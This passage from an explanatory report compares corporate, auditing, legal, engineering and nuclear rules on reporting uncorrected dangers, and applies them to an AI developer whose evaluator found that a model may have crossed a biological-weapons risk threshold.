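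Neither court held a trial, so the claims remained allegations. But the decisions are useful to the evaluator because both courts looked for a regular way for bad news to get from staff to the board.

### Officers and the duty to report upward

In the McDonald's case in 2023, a Delaware court expressly held for the first time that officers, like directors, owe oversight duties. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, alleging that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation, and that he had harassed staff himself. Employees had filed two rounds of coordinated complaints with a federal agency and staged walkouts in more than thirty cities.

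Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight. A board may meet only six to ten times a year, while officers run the business every day and see problems much sooner. Officers are also agents, so they must pass on what they learn. A red flag is by definition something the officer's superiors would want to know. An officer must therefore look for red flags, report them upward, and deal with those in his own area.

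What an officer has to watch depends on his area of responsibility. A chief executive or chief compliance officer probably has to watch the whole company, while a finance chief watches finance. But Laster added that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it falls outside his department.

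Laster discusses an airline case that is closer to AI safety than McDonald's is. Tower Air's director of safety allegedly told its officers about faulty maintenance, and they did nothing. In 2005, a federal appeals court allowed a claim against the officers to proceed, noting that lives were at stake. The court was "less sure" whether the officers could also be liable for failing to tell the board, and left that question open. McDonald's gives a clearer basis for a duty to tell the board.

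### Bad faith

Failing in this duty rarely leads to personal liability, because a plaintiff has to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. For an officer, bad faith means consciously failing to make a good-faith effort to set up an information system, or consciously ignoring red flags. Laster considered making officers liable for gross negligence, which in Delaware already means something close to recklessness, but chose the stricter bad-faith test for oversight claims. He accepted that judges are prone to hindsight bias and that the fear of lawsuits could keep good people from serving.

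This is in some tension with *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), in which another Delaware judge held that officers must give a superior officer or the board material information about their work. He held that officers could be liable if they failed to do so through disloyalty or gross negligence. An officer who withholds one vital report might therefore face a claim under a somewhat lower standard than one who fails to oversee his department.

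Getting to court is another obstacle because the claim belongs to the company. The board decides whether to bring it, unless shareholders can show that asking the board would be futile or that it wrongly refused their request. This rule ended the case against Fairhurst. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants* (2023) rejected the claims against McDonald's directors on 1 March. *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (Laster, 2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst the same day, because the shareholders could no longer argue that the directors faced liability themselves and so couldn't judge it impartially. The suit ended five weeks after the January ruling on officers, which Simpson Thacher (2023) described as widely covered.

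Bainbridge (2023), a corporate law scholar, complained after the January ruling that this kind of liability "just keeps growing and growing". But Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* concludes from the March dismissal that courts haven't lowered the standard for liability, and that directors meet their duty by making a good-faith effort to respond to reports of trouble. Courts have recognised duties in more situations, but a fiduciary who responds sensibly to a warning is still very unlikely to be held liable for doing too little.

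### The head of safety at an AI developer

The evaluator sent her report to the head of her department. Whether he is an officer depends on his appointment and authority, not his title. Even if he isn't, he has an agent's duty to inform the company. If he is an officer and model safety is his area, he should deal with the danger or report it upward.

He could begin by restricting the engineers' access to the model, if he has the power. Otherwise, he has to tell someone who does. Delaware courts haven't decided what an AI developer's directors must see, but *Marchand* and *Boeing* suggest that a summary saying only "testing continues" wouldn't be enough. The directors need to know that a model may have crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, that staff are still using it, and which safeguards are missing. They should also be told why the result might be wrong. If half of the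 alarms from this kind of test are false, as in the earlier example, leaving out the error rate could mislead them as badly as leaving out the alarm.

An officer can fix a routine fault without reporting the failed test to the full board, and a director who gets 400 alerts a month will miss the important one. But the full board should be told when a model crosses a catastrophic-risk threshold, especially if management has decided to keep using the model.

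It is also unclear whether oversight law covers AI risk at all. Delaware courts have been much more willing to find that directors breached their duties when they ignored violations of law than when they misjudged a business risk. A shareholder suit over the SolarWinds cyberattack failed in 2022 partly for this reason. Before SB 53, a developer's board could have argued that ignoring its voluntary safety framework was at worst a poor business decision. California law now prohibits large developers from violating their frameworks, so a violation that the board ignores looks more like the red flags in earlier cases. No court seems to have tested this argument yet.

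One report from the head of safety to the chief executive may be enough at first, since *Hampshire* allows an officer to inform a superior officer instead of the board. But if three weeks pass and he can see that nothing has changed, he now knows that the chief executive isn't acting on a serious warning. Good faith then favours reporting to the board or its safety committee, particularly if the chief executive controls what the directors see. New evidence, such as a successful attempt to get round the model's safeguards, also calls for a new report. He probably wouldn't be personally liable for stopping after the first report, since he could hardly be said to have consciously ignored a danger he reported, but doing the job well requires much more than avoiding liability.

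### When the board does nothing

Once the directors know about a concern, they can no longer claim that the information never reached them. SB 53's quarterly reports to officers and directors could have the same effect, since directors would receive both the concern and the response to it in writing.

Directors who know about a danger don't have to agree with the person who reported it. If they read the evaluator's result, ask for a second test, hear from people on both sides and keep the model in use with some added monitoring, courts will normally defer to them. They may be wrong, even disastrously wrong, without acting in bad faith. If they refuse to discuss the result, or postpone the discussion at every meeting while the danger continues, a claim that they ignored red flags becomes much more plausible.

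Directors and officers of Delaware companies may not deliberately cause the company to break the law, even if they expect this to be profitable. If the board tells the head of safety to ignore a legally required safeguard, obeying would still breach his duty of loyalty to the company. He should refuse to take part, and may have to resign.

Even then, his fiduciary duty doesn't require him to call a regulator. Delaware's oversight rules direct information up to the board and leave enforcement to the board, shareholders or, after a bankruptcy, a trustee. An individual director can demand documents, ask for a meeting, vote against the decision and have her dissent recorded. An employee below the board has fewer options, and whether she may report outside the company depends on confidentiality and whistleblower law.

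Shareholders investigating possible wrongdoing may ask to inspect a Delaware company's records, but since 2025 the law has limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes and materials. A warning is therefore harder for them to find if it stays in a department head's inbox than if it is included in the board papers.

### Public benefit corporations

Some AI developers are Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form that seems to require more of directors than an ordinary company does. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Directors of an ordinary company can also consider public safety, but they normally have to connect it to shareholders' long-term interests.

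Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. OpenAI moved its business into one, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024.

This status gives the head of safety a better argument inside the company. If the charter commits the company to developing AI for humanity's benefit, a director can't easily dismiss a biological weapons risk as irrelevant to the business. Such a commitment should also make it easier to argue that safety is mission critical in the sense used in *Marchand*. But the ordinary oversight duties still apply, with the same demanding test for liability.

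The public gains very few enforceable rights. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing requirement. At an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be a $10 billion stake in a developer worth $500 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million can be enough. The evaluator may own some stock, but probably not that much.

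OpenAI's arrangements go further than the statute. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose its restructuring on several conditions, including that directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, so an OpenAI employee whose concern has stalled in the business could take it to the committee. The attorney general can enforce these commitments, but they don't oblige employees to tell the attorney general that the company has broken them.

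## What must auditors and lawyers do when a client does not correct a problem?

Company law provides for warnings to reach the board but mostly doesn't require them to go further. US securities law goes further for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's accounts and give an opinion that investors rely on. If an auditor finds that a company has broken the law in a way that matters to its accounts, and the directors don't correct the problem, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, must be told within days. The company's lawyers must also take a warning up to the board, but they can usually choose whether to report it to the SEC.

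### Section 10A step by step

The auditor's duty comes from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress added in 1995. OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1* reproduces the text.

The procedure starts when an audit firm becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". An illegal act is anything that violates a law or a rule with the force of law, and at this stage it need not affect the accounts. DiBianco and Lawrence (2007), in *Investigation and Reporting Obligations Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act*, point out that the SEC reads the definition widely enough to include employees' personal misconduct outside work.

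The firm must then work out whether an illegal act probably happened and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) explains that the auditor should, if possible, question managers senior to the people involved. If their answers don't satisfy the auditor, it must consult the company's lawyers or other specialists and, if necessary, do more tests.

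In practice the company often investigates itself. As DiBianco and Lawrence describe it, auditors regard legality as a question for lawyers, so the company's own lawyers or an outside law firm investigate, sometimes supervised by the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. But the auditor doesn't have to accept the result. It can also stop work on the audit until the investigation ends, which may make the accounts late. Investors notice late accounts, and a delay can breach the terms of a company's loans.

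Unless the illegal act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed. An audit firm that told only the finance chief and trusted him to pass it on would not meet this requirement. The AI evaluator, who has sent one report to her head of department, would not meet it either.

The auditor must next report directly to the full board if it reaches three conclusions:

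1. the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor;
2. senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so; and
3. the auditor can reasonably expect this failure to justify a departure from its standard audit report, or its resignation.

The directors may have known about the illegal act for weeks. In the report, the auditor tells them that it considers the response inadequate, and this starts a deadline.

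The company has one business day after the board receives the auditor's report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, whether or not it resigns.

The company therefore gets the first chance to explain itself. Under Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, it may send the SEC either the auditor's report or its own summary of it, and may add its views. Directors who disagree with the auditor can say so, but they can't keep the SEC from learning about the dispute.

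### An example from Monday to Thursday

Suppose a listed maker of hospital scanners reports $400 million of revenue for the year to 30 September 2026. Its auditor discovers that $60 million came from sales with secret side letters, which let the hospitals return the machines for a full refund. On 16 November the auditor tells the finance chief and the audit committee. They promise to look into it, but three weeks later the figures haven't changed.

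On Monday 7 December, the audit firm reviews the file. The doubtful sales are 15% of revenue, nobody has corrected them, and the firm couldn't sign its usual opinion on these accounts. It has reached all three conclusions, so it writes its report.

The board receives the report on Tuesday 8 December.

The company has until the end of Wednesday 9 December to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. A call from the chairman saying that the lawyers are drafting it isn't enough. If the auditor doesn't receive its copy, it must act even if the company has notified the SEC.

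The auditor does not receive a copy, so it must deliver its report to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant on Thursday 10 December. It can also resign that day, or stay on and refuse to approve the accounts.

Only the last two of these deadlines are fixed. The earlier steps depend on phrases such as "as soon as practicable" and "timely", so the three weeks in November and December could easily have been three months. The fixed deadlines do not begin to run while an auditor keeps accepting promises of action.

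### Immunity and penalties

Nobody can win a private lawsuit against the audit firm over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under this procedure. Even if the scanner company turns out to have had a good explanation for its side letters, it can't recover damages from the firm over the report. The immunity also applies when the company forwards a copy of the auditor's report.

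The immunity is narrow, however. Investors can still sue over a careless audit in an earlier year, the SEC can still bring its own case, and the provision doesn't protect a firm that gives the report to a newspaper. Section 10A also doesn't stop the client from hiring another auditor.

An audit firm that wilfully fails to send a required report risks a civil penalty, as does anyone who caused the failure. Unlike most employees, the firm therefore takes a greater risk by staying silent than by reporting. The SEC also treats the notices as confidential investigative records, so an auditor's accusation does not automatically become public. Other rules may still require a public announcement, for instance when an auditor resigns.

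All of this applies to the firm. A junior auditor whose partners ignore her is in much the same position as the AI evaluator. If she wants to go to the SEC herself and qualify for an award, separate whistleblower rules apply, which can require her to wait 120 days.

### How often auditors use it

Auditors hardly ever file these reports with the SEC. The GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports from the start of the requirement in 1996 to 15 May 2003. Of the companies involved, eight had faced SEC action and ten were under active investigation. The SEC had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had shut down or had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

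Later figures are SEC estimates made to justify its paperwork. An earlier edition of the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimated an average of about five reports a year over the first 15 years. The 2025 edition gave the same average over 29 years, which implies about 145 reports in total. Several thousand companies file audited accounts with the SEC, so in a typical year fewer than one in a thousand is the subject of a report.

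Outsiders can't check much of this. Francine (2012), a writer on auditing, filed a freedom of information request for the number of reports since 2007. The SEC withheld the records because the reports are confidential and some related to ongoing investigations.

### What the enforcement cases show

By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts, according to GAO. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years.

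In the best-known case, the SEC alleged that Xerox used improper accounting between 1997 and 2000 to close a $3 billion gap between its actual and reported results. KPMG was Xerox's auditor, and its staff at Xerox's sites allegedly warned the firm's senior partners about the accounting repeatedly. KPMG told Xerox's finance chief and the head of its audit committee that certain practices were wrong, but the SEC faulted the firm for not going to the board and the full committee until an SEC investigation had begun. KPMG settled in 2005 for $22.475 million, nearly half of which was a penalty and most of the rest its audit fees.

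DiBianco and Lawrence, who practised at a law firm that defends companies, object that this standard is hard to apply during an audit. A dispute over accounting may look like an honest disagreement, and the auditor has to judge whether the client is acting in good faith. Auditors therefore also face the problem of the reasoned rejection, even though they have extensive accounting rules to consult.

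Other auditors missed much plainer signs. PKF, a British firm, audited a software company whose customers had supposedly confirmed what they owed. None of the confirmations was an original, and many were in identical or similar handwriting. The SEC alleged that PKF neither investigated properly nor told the company's directors, and PKF settled for a $2 million penalty plus its fees. In another settled case, a partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers accepted a three-year bar after his team failed to fully investigate a suspicious $9.5 million sale.

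In most of these cases, the auditor went wrong at the first steps, before any deadline for telling the SEC could begin. The same is true of the auditors of Satyam, an Indian technology company with a huge accounting fraud. Francine notes that the SEC penalised them in 2011 for poor procedures for detecting illegal acts, not for failing to report any. She asked the SEC for cases filed between January 2007 and September 2011 against auditors who failed to report, and it said its search had found none. The search may have missed some, but the result suggests that there were very few.

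Enforcement has weakened further since then. Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* (2026) reports that accounting and auditing cases fell by roughly 68% in 2025. The SEC set up the new unit in August 2026, partly to pursue auditors. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) counts 348 SEC actions of all kinds that fiscal year, down from 456. The auditor cases it describes concern accounting rules, audit quality and independence, and it describes none of them as a failure to report an illegal act.

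### Whether rare use means failure or deterrence

John Dingell, the congressman who asked GAO for its count, called the numbers "abysmal" and asked where the missing reports were. His letter, published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003), compared the 29 reports made in more than seven years with the roughly 600 cases that the SEC's enforcement division handled in a single year. About 23% of those cases, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing.

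The accounting profession answered that clients usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it. The SEC's 2025 statement gives this view some support, saying that the requirement gives auditors "additional leverage" over management. If the scanner company's directors know that the SEC will learn of the side letters within two days of a formal report, they have a strong reason to correct the accounts first, so a rule that works this way produces few reports.

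The count is consistent with each of these explanations. Suppose auditors discover 100 material illegal acts a year and report five to the SEC. If clients correct the other 95, the rule is working perfectly. If clients correct only 50, it is failing in the 45 cases that are neither corrected nor reported.

A better test is to take frauds that were discovered another way and check what the auditor knew. The SEC did a little of this early on. The GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* records that auditors had filed six reports by December 1999, and that the SEC had found seven more cases where a report might have been required. The SEC cleared four of these and was still pursuing the other three. If all three were real failures, auditors missed a third of the nine reports they should have made, not counting any cases the SEC never noticed.

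Dingell's comparison has a weakness too, because many of those enforcement cases probably involved frauds that the auditor never detected and so couldn't report. Section 10A requires procedures designed to detect illegal acts, which are meant to prevent wilful blindness, but the cases above suggest that auditors sometimes prefer not to ask. On this evidence, the threat of a report probably helps auditors who are willing to confront a client but does much less to influence those who aren't.

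### BCCI and the British duty

Under British law, auditors of financial firms report to the regulator more directly. This arrangement dates from the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in about 70 countries and had its headquarters in London and its holding company in Luxembourg. Regulators led by the Bank of England closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported fraud on an enormous scale.

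At that time, the Banking Act 1987 let auditors give information to the Bank of England without breaching their duty of confidentiality, but did not require them to. Sir Thomas Bingham, a senior judge, led the official inquiry into the supervision of BCCI and reported in October 1992. He recommended making such reporting a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

One argument for the change is that if the law only permits reporting, every report is the auditor's own choice, and the client can hold it against him. If the law requires the report, the auditor can say he had no option. The argument against it is that clients may tell their auditors less. That is a real drawback, but a bank needs an audit to operate, so it can't simply stop talking to its auditor.

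The current duty comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made under it. The auditor of a bank, insurer or other regulated firm must tell the regulator if he reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a regulatory requirement and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator. He must also report if he believes the firm may be unable to stay in business. He must report a breach even if it doesn't affect the accounts, and he doesn't have to give the board a chance to act first. British auditing standards require him to go to the regulator without warning the directors if the matter casts doubt on their integrity. The Act protects an auditor who reports in good faith.

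But a duty to tell the regulator only helps if the regulator acts. In April 1990, more than a year before the closure, Price Waterhouse told BCCI's directors that some transactions appeared to be false or deceitful, and the Bank of England learned of this soon afterwards. Bingham mainly criticised supervisors for not pursuing their suspicions hard enough. The new duty didn't guarantee regular contact either. In 2011 a House of Lords committee said bank auditors and regulators had met too rarely before the financial crisis, and called this a "dereliction of duty" on both sides.

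### The international accountants' code

Section 10A and the British rules cover audits of particular kinds of company. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code of ethics that many national professional bodies adopt. Since July 2017, the code has included rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations, known as NOCLAR. These rules apply to accountants who work inside companies as well as to auditors, and the laws they cover include those on the environment and public health and safety.

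An auditor who suspects a breach must first understand what happened and discuss it with management and, where appropriate, the board. The auditor should advise them to correct the breach, limit the damage and make any report the law requires. The auditor must then judge whether their response is good enough and whether the public interest calls for further action, based on what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. Senior accountants inside companies have similar duties, while junior ones mainly have to tell a superior.

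The further steps can include resigning or telling an authority, even where no law requires it. A disclosure that follows the code doesn't breach the accountant's professional duty of confidentiality, although national law can still forbid it. Disclosure may be appropriate under the code if, for example, a company is likely to sell products that harm public health or safety. The accountant should also consider whether any authority can deal with the matter and whether the law protects people who report. He may go to the authority immediately if he has reason to think that a breach of the law is imminent and would cause substantial harm.

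This is optional, although the board originally wanted to make it a duty. Its 2012 draft would have required accountants to report certain suspected illegal acts to an authority. Critics objected, among other things, that accountants in many countries would have no legal protection, and the board dropped the requirement. In the United States, the main professional body adopted its own version in 2022 but kept its client confidentiality rule, so a member generally needs the client's consent to tell an outside authority unless the law requires the report.

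### Lawyers

After fraud brought down the energy company Enron in 2001, Congress ordered the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. The resulting rules, 17 CFR Part 205, took effect in August 2003.

The SEC's conduct rules for lawyers cover breaches of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and similar violations. A lawyer who becomes aware of credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then look into it. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must report to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the whole board. She can go straight to the directors if she reasonably thinks reporting to the officers would be futile.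 If the directors don't respond appropriately either, she must explain to them why she is dissatisfied, but she has no further duty to report.

The company can give an appropriate response without making a correction. It can show that there was no violation, or, with the directors' consent, ask another lawyer to review the evidence and rely on advice that it has a reasonable defence. A junior lawyer can meet her duty by telling her supervising lawyer.

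Part 205 allows a lawyer to go to the SEC but doesn't require it. She may disclose confidential information to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to repair such an injury if the company used her services in causing it, or to stop the company from lying to the SEC in an investigation.

In November 2002 the SEC had proposed a stronger rule, which included a "noisy withdrawal". If directors failed to deal with a continuing or imminent violation that was likely to do substantial financial harm, an outside lawyer would have had to resign, tell the SEC within one business day that she had done so for "professional considerations", and disown any document she had helped to file that she believed was misleading. She wouldn't have had to say what was wrong, but the SEC would have known which company to investigate. An in-house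 lawyer could have kept her job, but would have had to disown the documents. Many lawyers protested that clients would stop confiding in them. In January 2003 the SEC proposed an alternative under which the company would announce the lawyer's withdrawal, but it never adopted either version.

Professional conduct rules follow a similar pattern. Each state writes its own, usually based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 1.13 applies when a company's lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury. She must normally refer the matter to a higher authority, up to the board if necessary. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, she may disclose what is necessary to prevent substantial injury *to the company*. Danger to the public comes under Model Rule 1.6, which allows a lawyer to reveal information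 to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

Some states require more disclosure than the model rules, and others permit less. Illinois requires lawyers to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, requires company lawyers to report problems up within the company but doesn't give them the model rule's permission to report outside it. Its exception for deadly harm covers only criminal acts. A San Francisco lawyer who learned of the evaluator's test result would therefore have difficulty disclosing it, since letting staff use a dangerous model isn't in itself a crime. Even under the model rule, a 10% chance of catastrophe falls well short of the standard of reasonably certain death.

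The usual defence of this difference between lawyers and auditors is that clients need to be able to tell a lawyer everything, partly so that the lawyer can talk them out of breaking the law. Auditors need candour too, but investors rely on their opinion, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog". An AI evaluator looks more like an auditor if her company cites her results to reassure the public, and more like a lawyer if it uses them only as private advice. If she takes her concern to the company's legal department, the lawyers there will still be representing the company, not her.

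### How much of this fits an AI developer

Section 10A applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or filed to register them, so it does not cover a developer that has done neither. Suppose the evaluator's company is listed, and its auditor learns that staff are using the model without a safeguard that the safety framework requires. This could be an illegal act under SB 53, so the auditor would have to look into it and tell the audit committee.

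The procedure would probably stop there, because the auditor would struggle to find a material effect on the accounts. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The PCAOB's staff warn that even a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large liability or loss of revenue, as a biological attack certainly would. But to apply that reasoning here, the auditor would have to estimate how likely the attack is. And if the dangerous use broke no law, Section 10A wouldn't apply.

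Auditors also have a recognised standard, which AI evaluators largely lack. The rules on when a sale counts as revenue come from outside the scanner company, and another accountant could check the auditor's conclusion against them. The evaluator's company set its own danger threshold and can change it, and specialists disagree about what her test shows. KPMG and the SEC disputed whether Xerox's accounting called for a report even though they had accounting rules to refer to, so an AI developer and its evaluator will disagree much more easily.

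The auditor's independence is even harder to copy. An audit firm can survive losing one of its many clients but not losing the right to audit, whereas the evaluator has one employer and no licence. An outside testing firm comes closer, but unless the developer is obliged to use a licensed tester, the developer can replace a strict firm with a more lenient one or with none. A law requiring audits of AI developers could change this if it also set standards for the auditors and gave someone the power to disqualify them. The developer would probably still pay the auditor, as audit clients do, and the enforcement cases show how much auditors can overlook for a client.

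Other parts of Section 10A would transfer quite easily because they don't depend on accounting. A rule for AI developers could require a tester to report an uncorrected danger to the board in writing, give the company a short time to notify a government office, and require the tester to send the report if the company didn't. It could also keep the report confidential, protect the tester from lawsuits and prevent the tester from resigning quietly. The British trigger would suit such a rule better than the American one because it depends on whether a breach matters to the regulator, so nobody would have to express a biological weapons risk as an effect on the accounts.

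One business day is enough for Section 10A because the arguments about the facts come earlier, during the auditor's inquiries, which have no deadline. The evaluator's company could reasonably ask for a second test before it notifies anyone, because her kind of test produces many false alarms. But staff would keep using the model in the meantime, so a rule for AI developers would need a deadline for the second test as well as for the notification.

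## What must engineers and staff in safety-regulated industries report?

Under Section 10A, an auditor has to tell the SEC about an uncorrected problem only if it matters to the accounts. Engineers' codes of ethics apply instead to danger to the public, and US laws on nuclear power and chemicals require companies to tell the government about certain hazards even when nobody has broken a rule. Unlike Section 10A, the nuclear and chemical rules also limit how long a company can investigate before reporting.

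### The overruled engineer

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a US membership body. Under its code of ethics, if someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

This rule requires engineers to report concerns outside their organization, even if De George's conditions on evidence, likely success and internal channels aren't met. But it doesn't name the authority or set a deadline, and it applies only after someone has overruled the engineer. The AI evaluator, who has had no answer for three weeks, could argue that her department head has in effect overruled her by letting engineers keep using the model, but he could reply that he is still considering her report.

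NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* quotes an older version of the rule, which covered danger to the public's safety, health, property or welfare. The current version refers to "life or property", which may exclude nonfatal illness, although the code still requires engineers to put public health first.

The code also forbids engineers to reveal facts without the client's or employer's consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. So an engineer who reports a danger under the code doesn't breach its confidentiality rule, though she may still breach her contract.

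### When reporting is a duty and when it is a right

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers, publishes opinions on how the code applies to particular cases. In Case 82-5, an engineer at a company that did defence work told his superiors that a subcontractor's plans would cause excessive costs and delays. They rejected his advice, and when he kept pressing, they put him on probation. The Board decided that he was not ethically obliged to keep trying to change the company's policy or to report his concerns to an authority, but had an ethical right to do so as a matter of conscience. In a later opinion, NSPE stressed that the case was an internal dispute that didn't directly involve public safety.

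The Board reached a different result for a city engineer, in a case that TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces. She realised that the city's sewage works couldn't cope with waste from food factories in the rainy season. She warned the city administrator, who put off a decision, and spoke privately to some council members. The administrator ordered her to discuss the problem with nobody else, and when she disobeyed he removed her responsibility for the sewage works. Heavy storms then forced the city to release waste into the river, a discharge that state law required it to report. The Board found that she was obliged to take the problem considerably further than the administrator and the council, probably to the state's water pollution agency. It added that her inaction made her look like an accessory, which is close to Davis's view of complicity.

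Both engineers persisted and both employers punished them, so the difference between the rulings comes from the danger to the public.

Some clients ask for secrecy. In an early case, a company hired a consultant to study the waste it wanted to discharge. He told the company that the discharge would breach water quality standards. It paid him, ended his contract and told him not to write a report. He later learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that the discharge would meet the standards. NSPE's Board decided that he had to report his findings to the authority once he knew of the hearing. It saw no breach of confidentiality, because a warning about the danger wouldn't disclose the company's technical processes or business affairs. Wilson and colleagues draw much the same distinction for AI, between a finding of risk and the testing method behind it.

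NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* concerns an engineer working for the lawyer of a landlord whose tenants were suing him over the condition of their building. The engineer found structural defects that put the tenants in immediate danger, but he kept them confidential because the lawyer told him the lawsuit required it. The Board held that he should have told the tenants and the public authorities. The lawyer's own professional rules might have permitted him to disclose the defects without requiring him to.

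An engineer may also have to report a problem outside their field. NSPE's *Case No. 22-5* (2023) recalls a structural engineer who learned that an occupied apartment building had electrical and mechanical faults. He wasn't qualified to assess them and mentioned them only briefly in his report to the client. The Board concluded that he had a duty to report the possible violations to the appropriate authority.

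In one case, an engineer had designed and built a barn, and its new owner removed some of the columns while extending it. The engineer told the town supervisor that the barn might collapse, but the town didn't act. NSPE approved of this first step and advised him to write to the owner too. If the town didn't deal with the danger within a specific period, he would have to go to county or state building officials.

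All of these safety cases involved a physical defect or a breach of a public standard, and an office was responsible for dealing with it. The rulings are much less useful to an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster and whose equally qualified colleagues disagree.

### The computing codes

Most people who build AI models are programmers and researchers. Their best-known codes of ethics come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, a society for electrical, electronics and computing engineers.

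The ACM's 2018 code requires computing professionals to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders don't act, the code says it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but that people should assess the situation first because careless reporting can itself do harm. The code therefore makes internal reporting a duty but leaves external reporting to the individual's judgment. It also allows professionals to disclose confidential information, though only to appropriate authorities, if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code. Evidence that an AI developer breached its own safety framework could fall under this exception.

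IEEE members agree to "disclose promptly" factors that might endanger the public or the environment. This duty applies before anyone has overruled them, but IEEE's code doesn't specify whom they must tell, so a member could argue that telling a manager is enough. A 1999 joint ACM and IEEE Computer Society code for software engineers is similarly flexible, requiring disclosure of dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities".

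The NSPE rule would give the evaluator the strongest argument for going outside her organization if her department head rejected her concern. The ACM code would have required her first report but would leave the next step to her. Under the IEEE code, she should act promptly, and waiting three weeks may not meet that standard.

### Codes without a licence

Many US states' licensing rules for engineers include a duty much like NSPE's. A state board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who ignores it. The Board of Ethical Review bases the duty partly on the licence, reasoning that because the state lets engineers practise, they should practise in its citizens' interests.

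Licensing boards may expect less than the Board of Ethical Review does. In a case that NSPE considered, an engineer working for an insurance company found a defect, reported it to the company in writing and asked a state board what else he should do. The state board replied that he had already fulfilled his professional obligation.

Many engineers need no licence, because most states exempt people who work on a manufacturer's own products. Software engineers rarely have one. The council that sets US licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

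Without a licence to revoke, a professional society can only threaten someone's membership. The ACM and IEEE can investigate complaints and expel members, but programmers don't have to join either and can keep their jobs if expelled. An employer could give a society's code more force by writing it into employment contracts. Otherwise, the code is mainly useful as an argument, since a manager will find it harder to dismiss an employee's concern as disloyalty if she says her profession requires her to report the danger.

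The societies can't do much to protect people who follow their codes. In one case NSPE considered, an engineer contacted a federal agency, and the engineer's supervisor responded by firing the engineer for insubordination. NSPE's Board could give an opinion on whether the dismissal was ethical but could not reverse it.

### Nuclear suppliers and the responsible officer

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 applies to individual directors and "responsible officers" of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for licensed nuclear facilities. They must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard.

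The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (10 CFR Part 21, 1977) defines a responsible officer as the president, a vice-president or someone else with executive authority over the work. It defines a substantial safety hazard as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the public's protection. The rules also cover services such as design, testing and consulting for safety-related parts, so a faulty analysis can count as a defect even if the part itself is sound.

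Suppose a company makes relays that help shut down reactors. On 1 September 2026, one of its engineers completes a record showing that a batch contains the wrong springs. This is a deviation, meaning a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. The company must evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. It must do this as soon as practicable, and no later than 31 October, when the 60-day limit ends.

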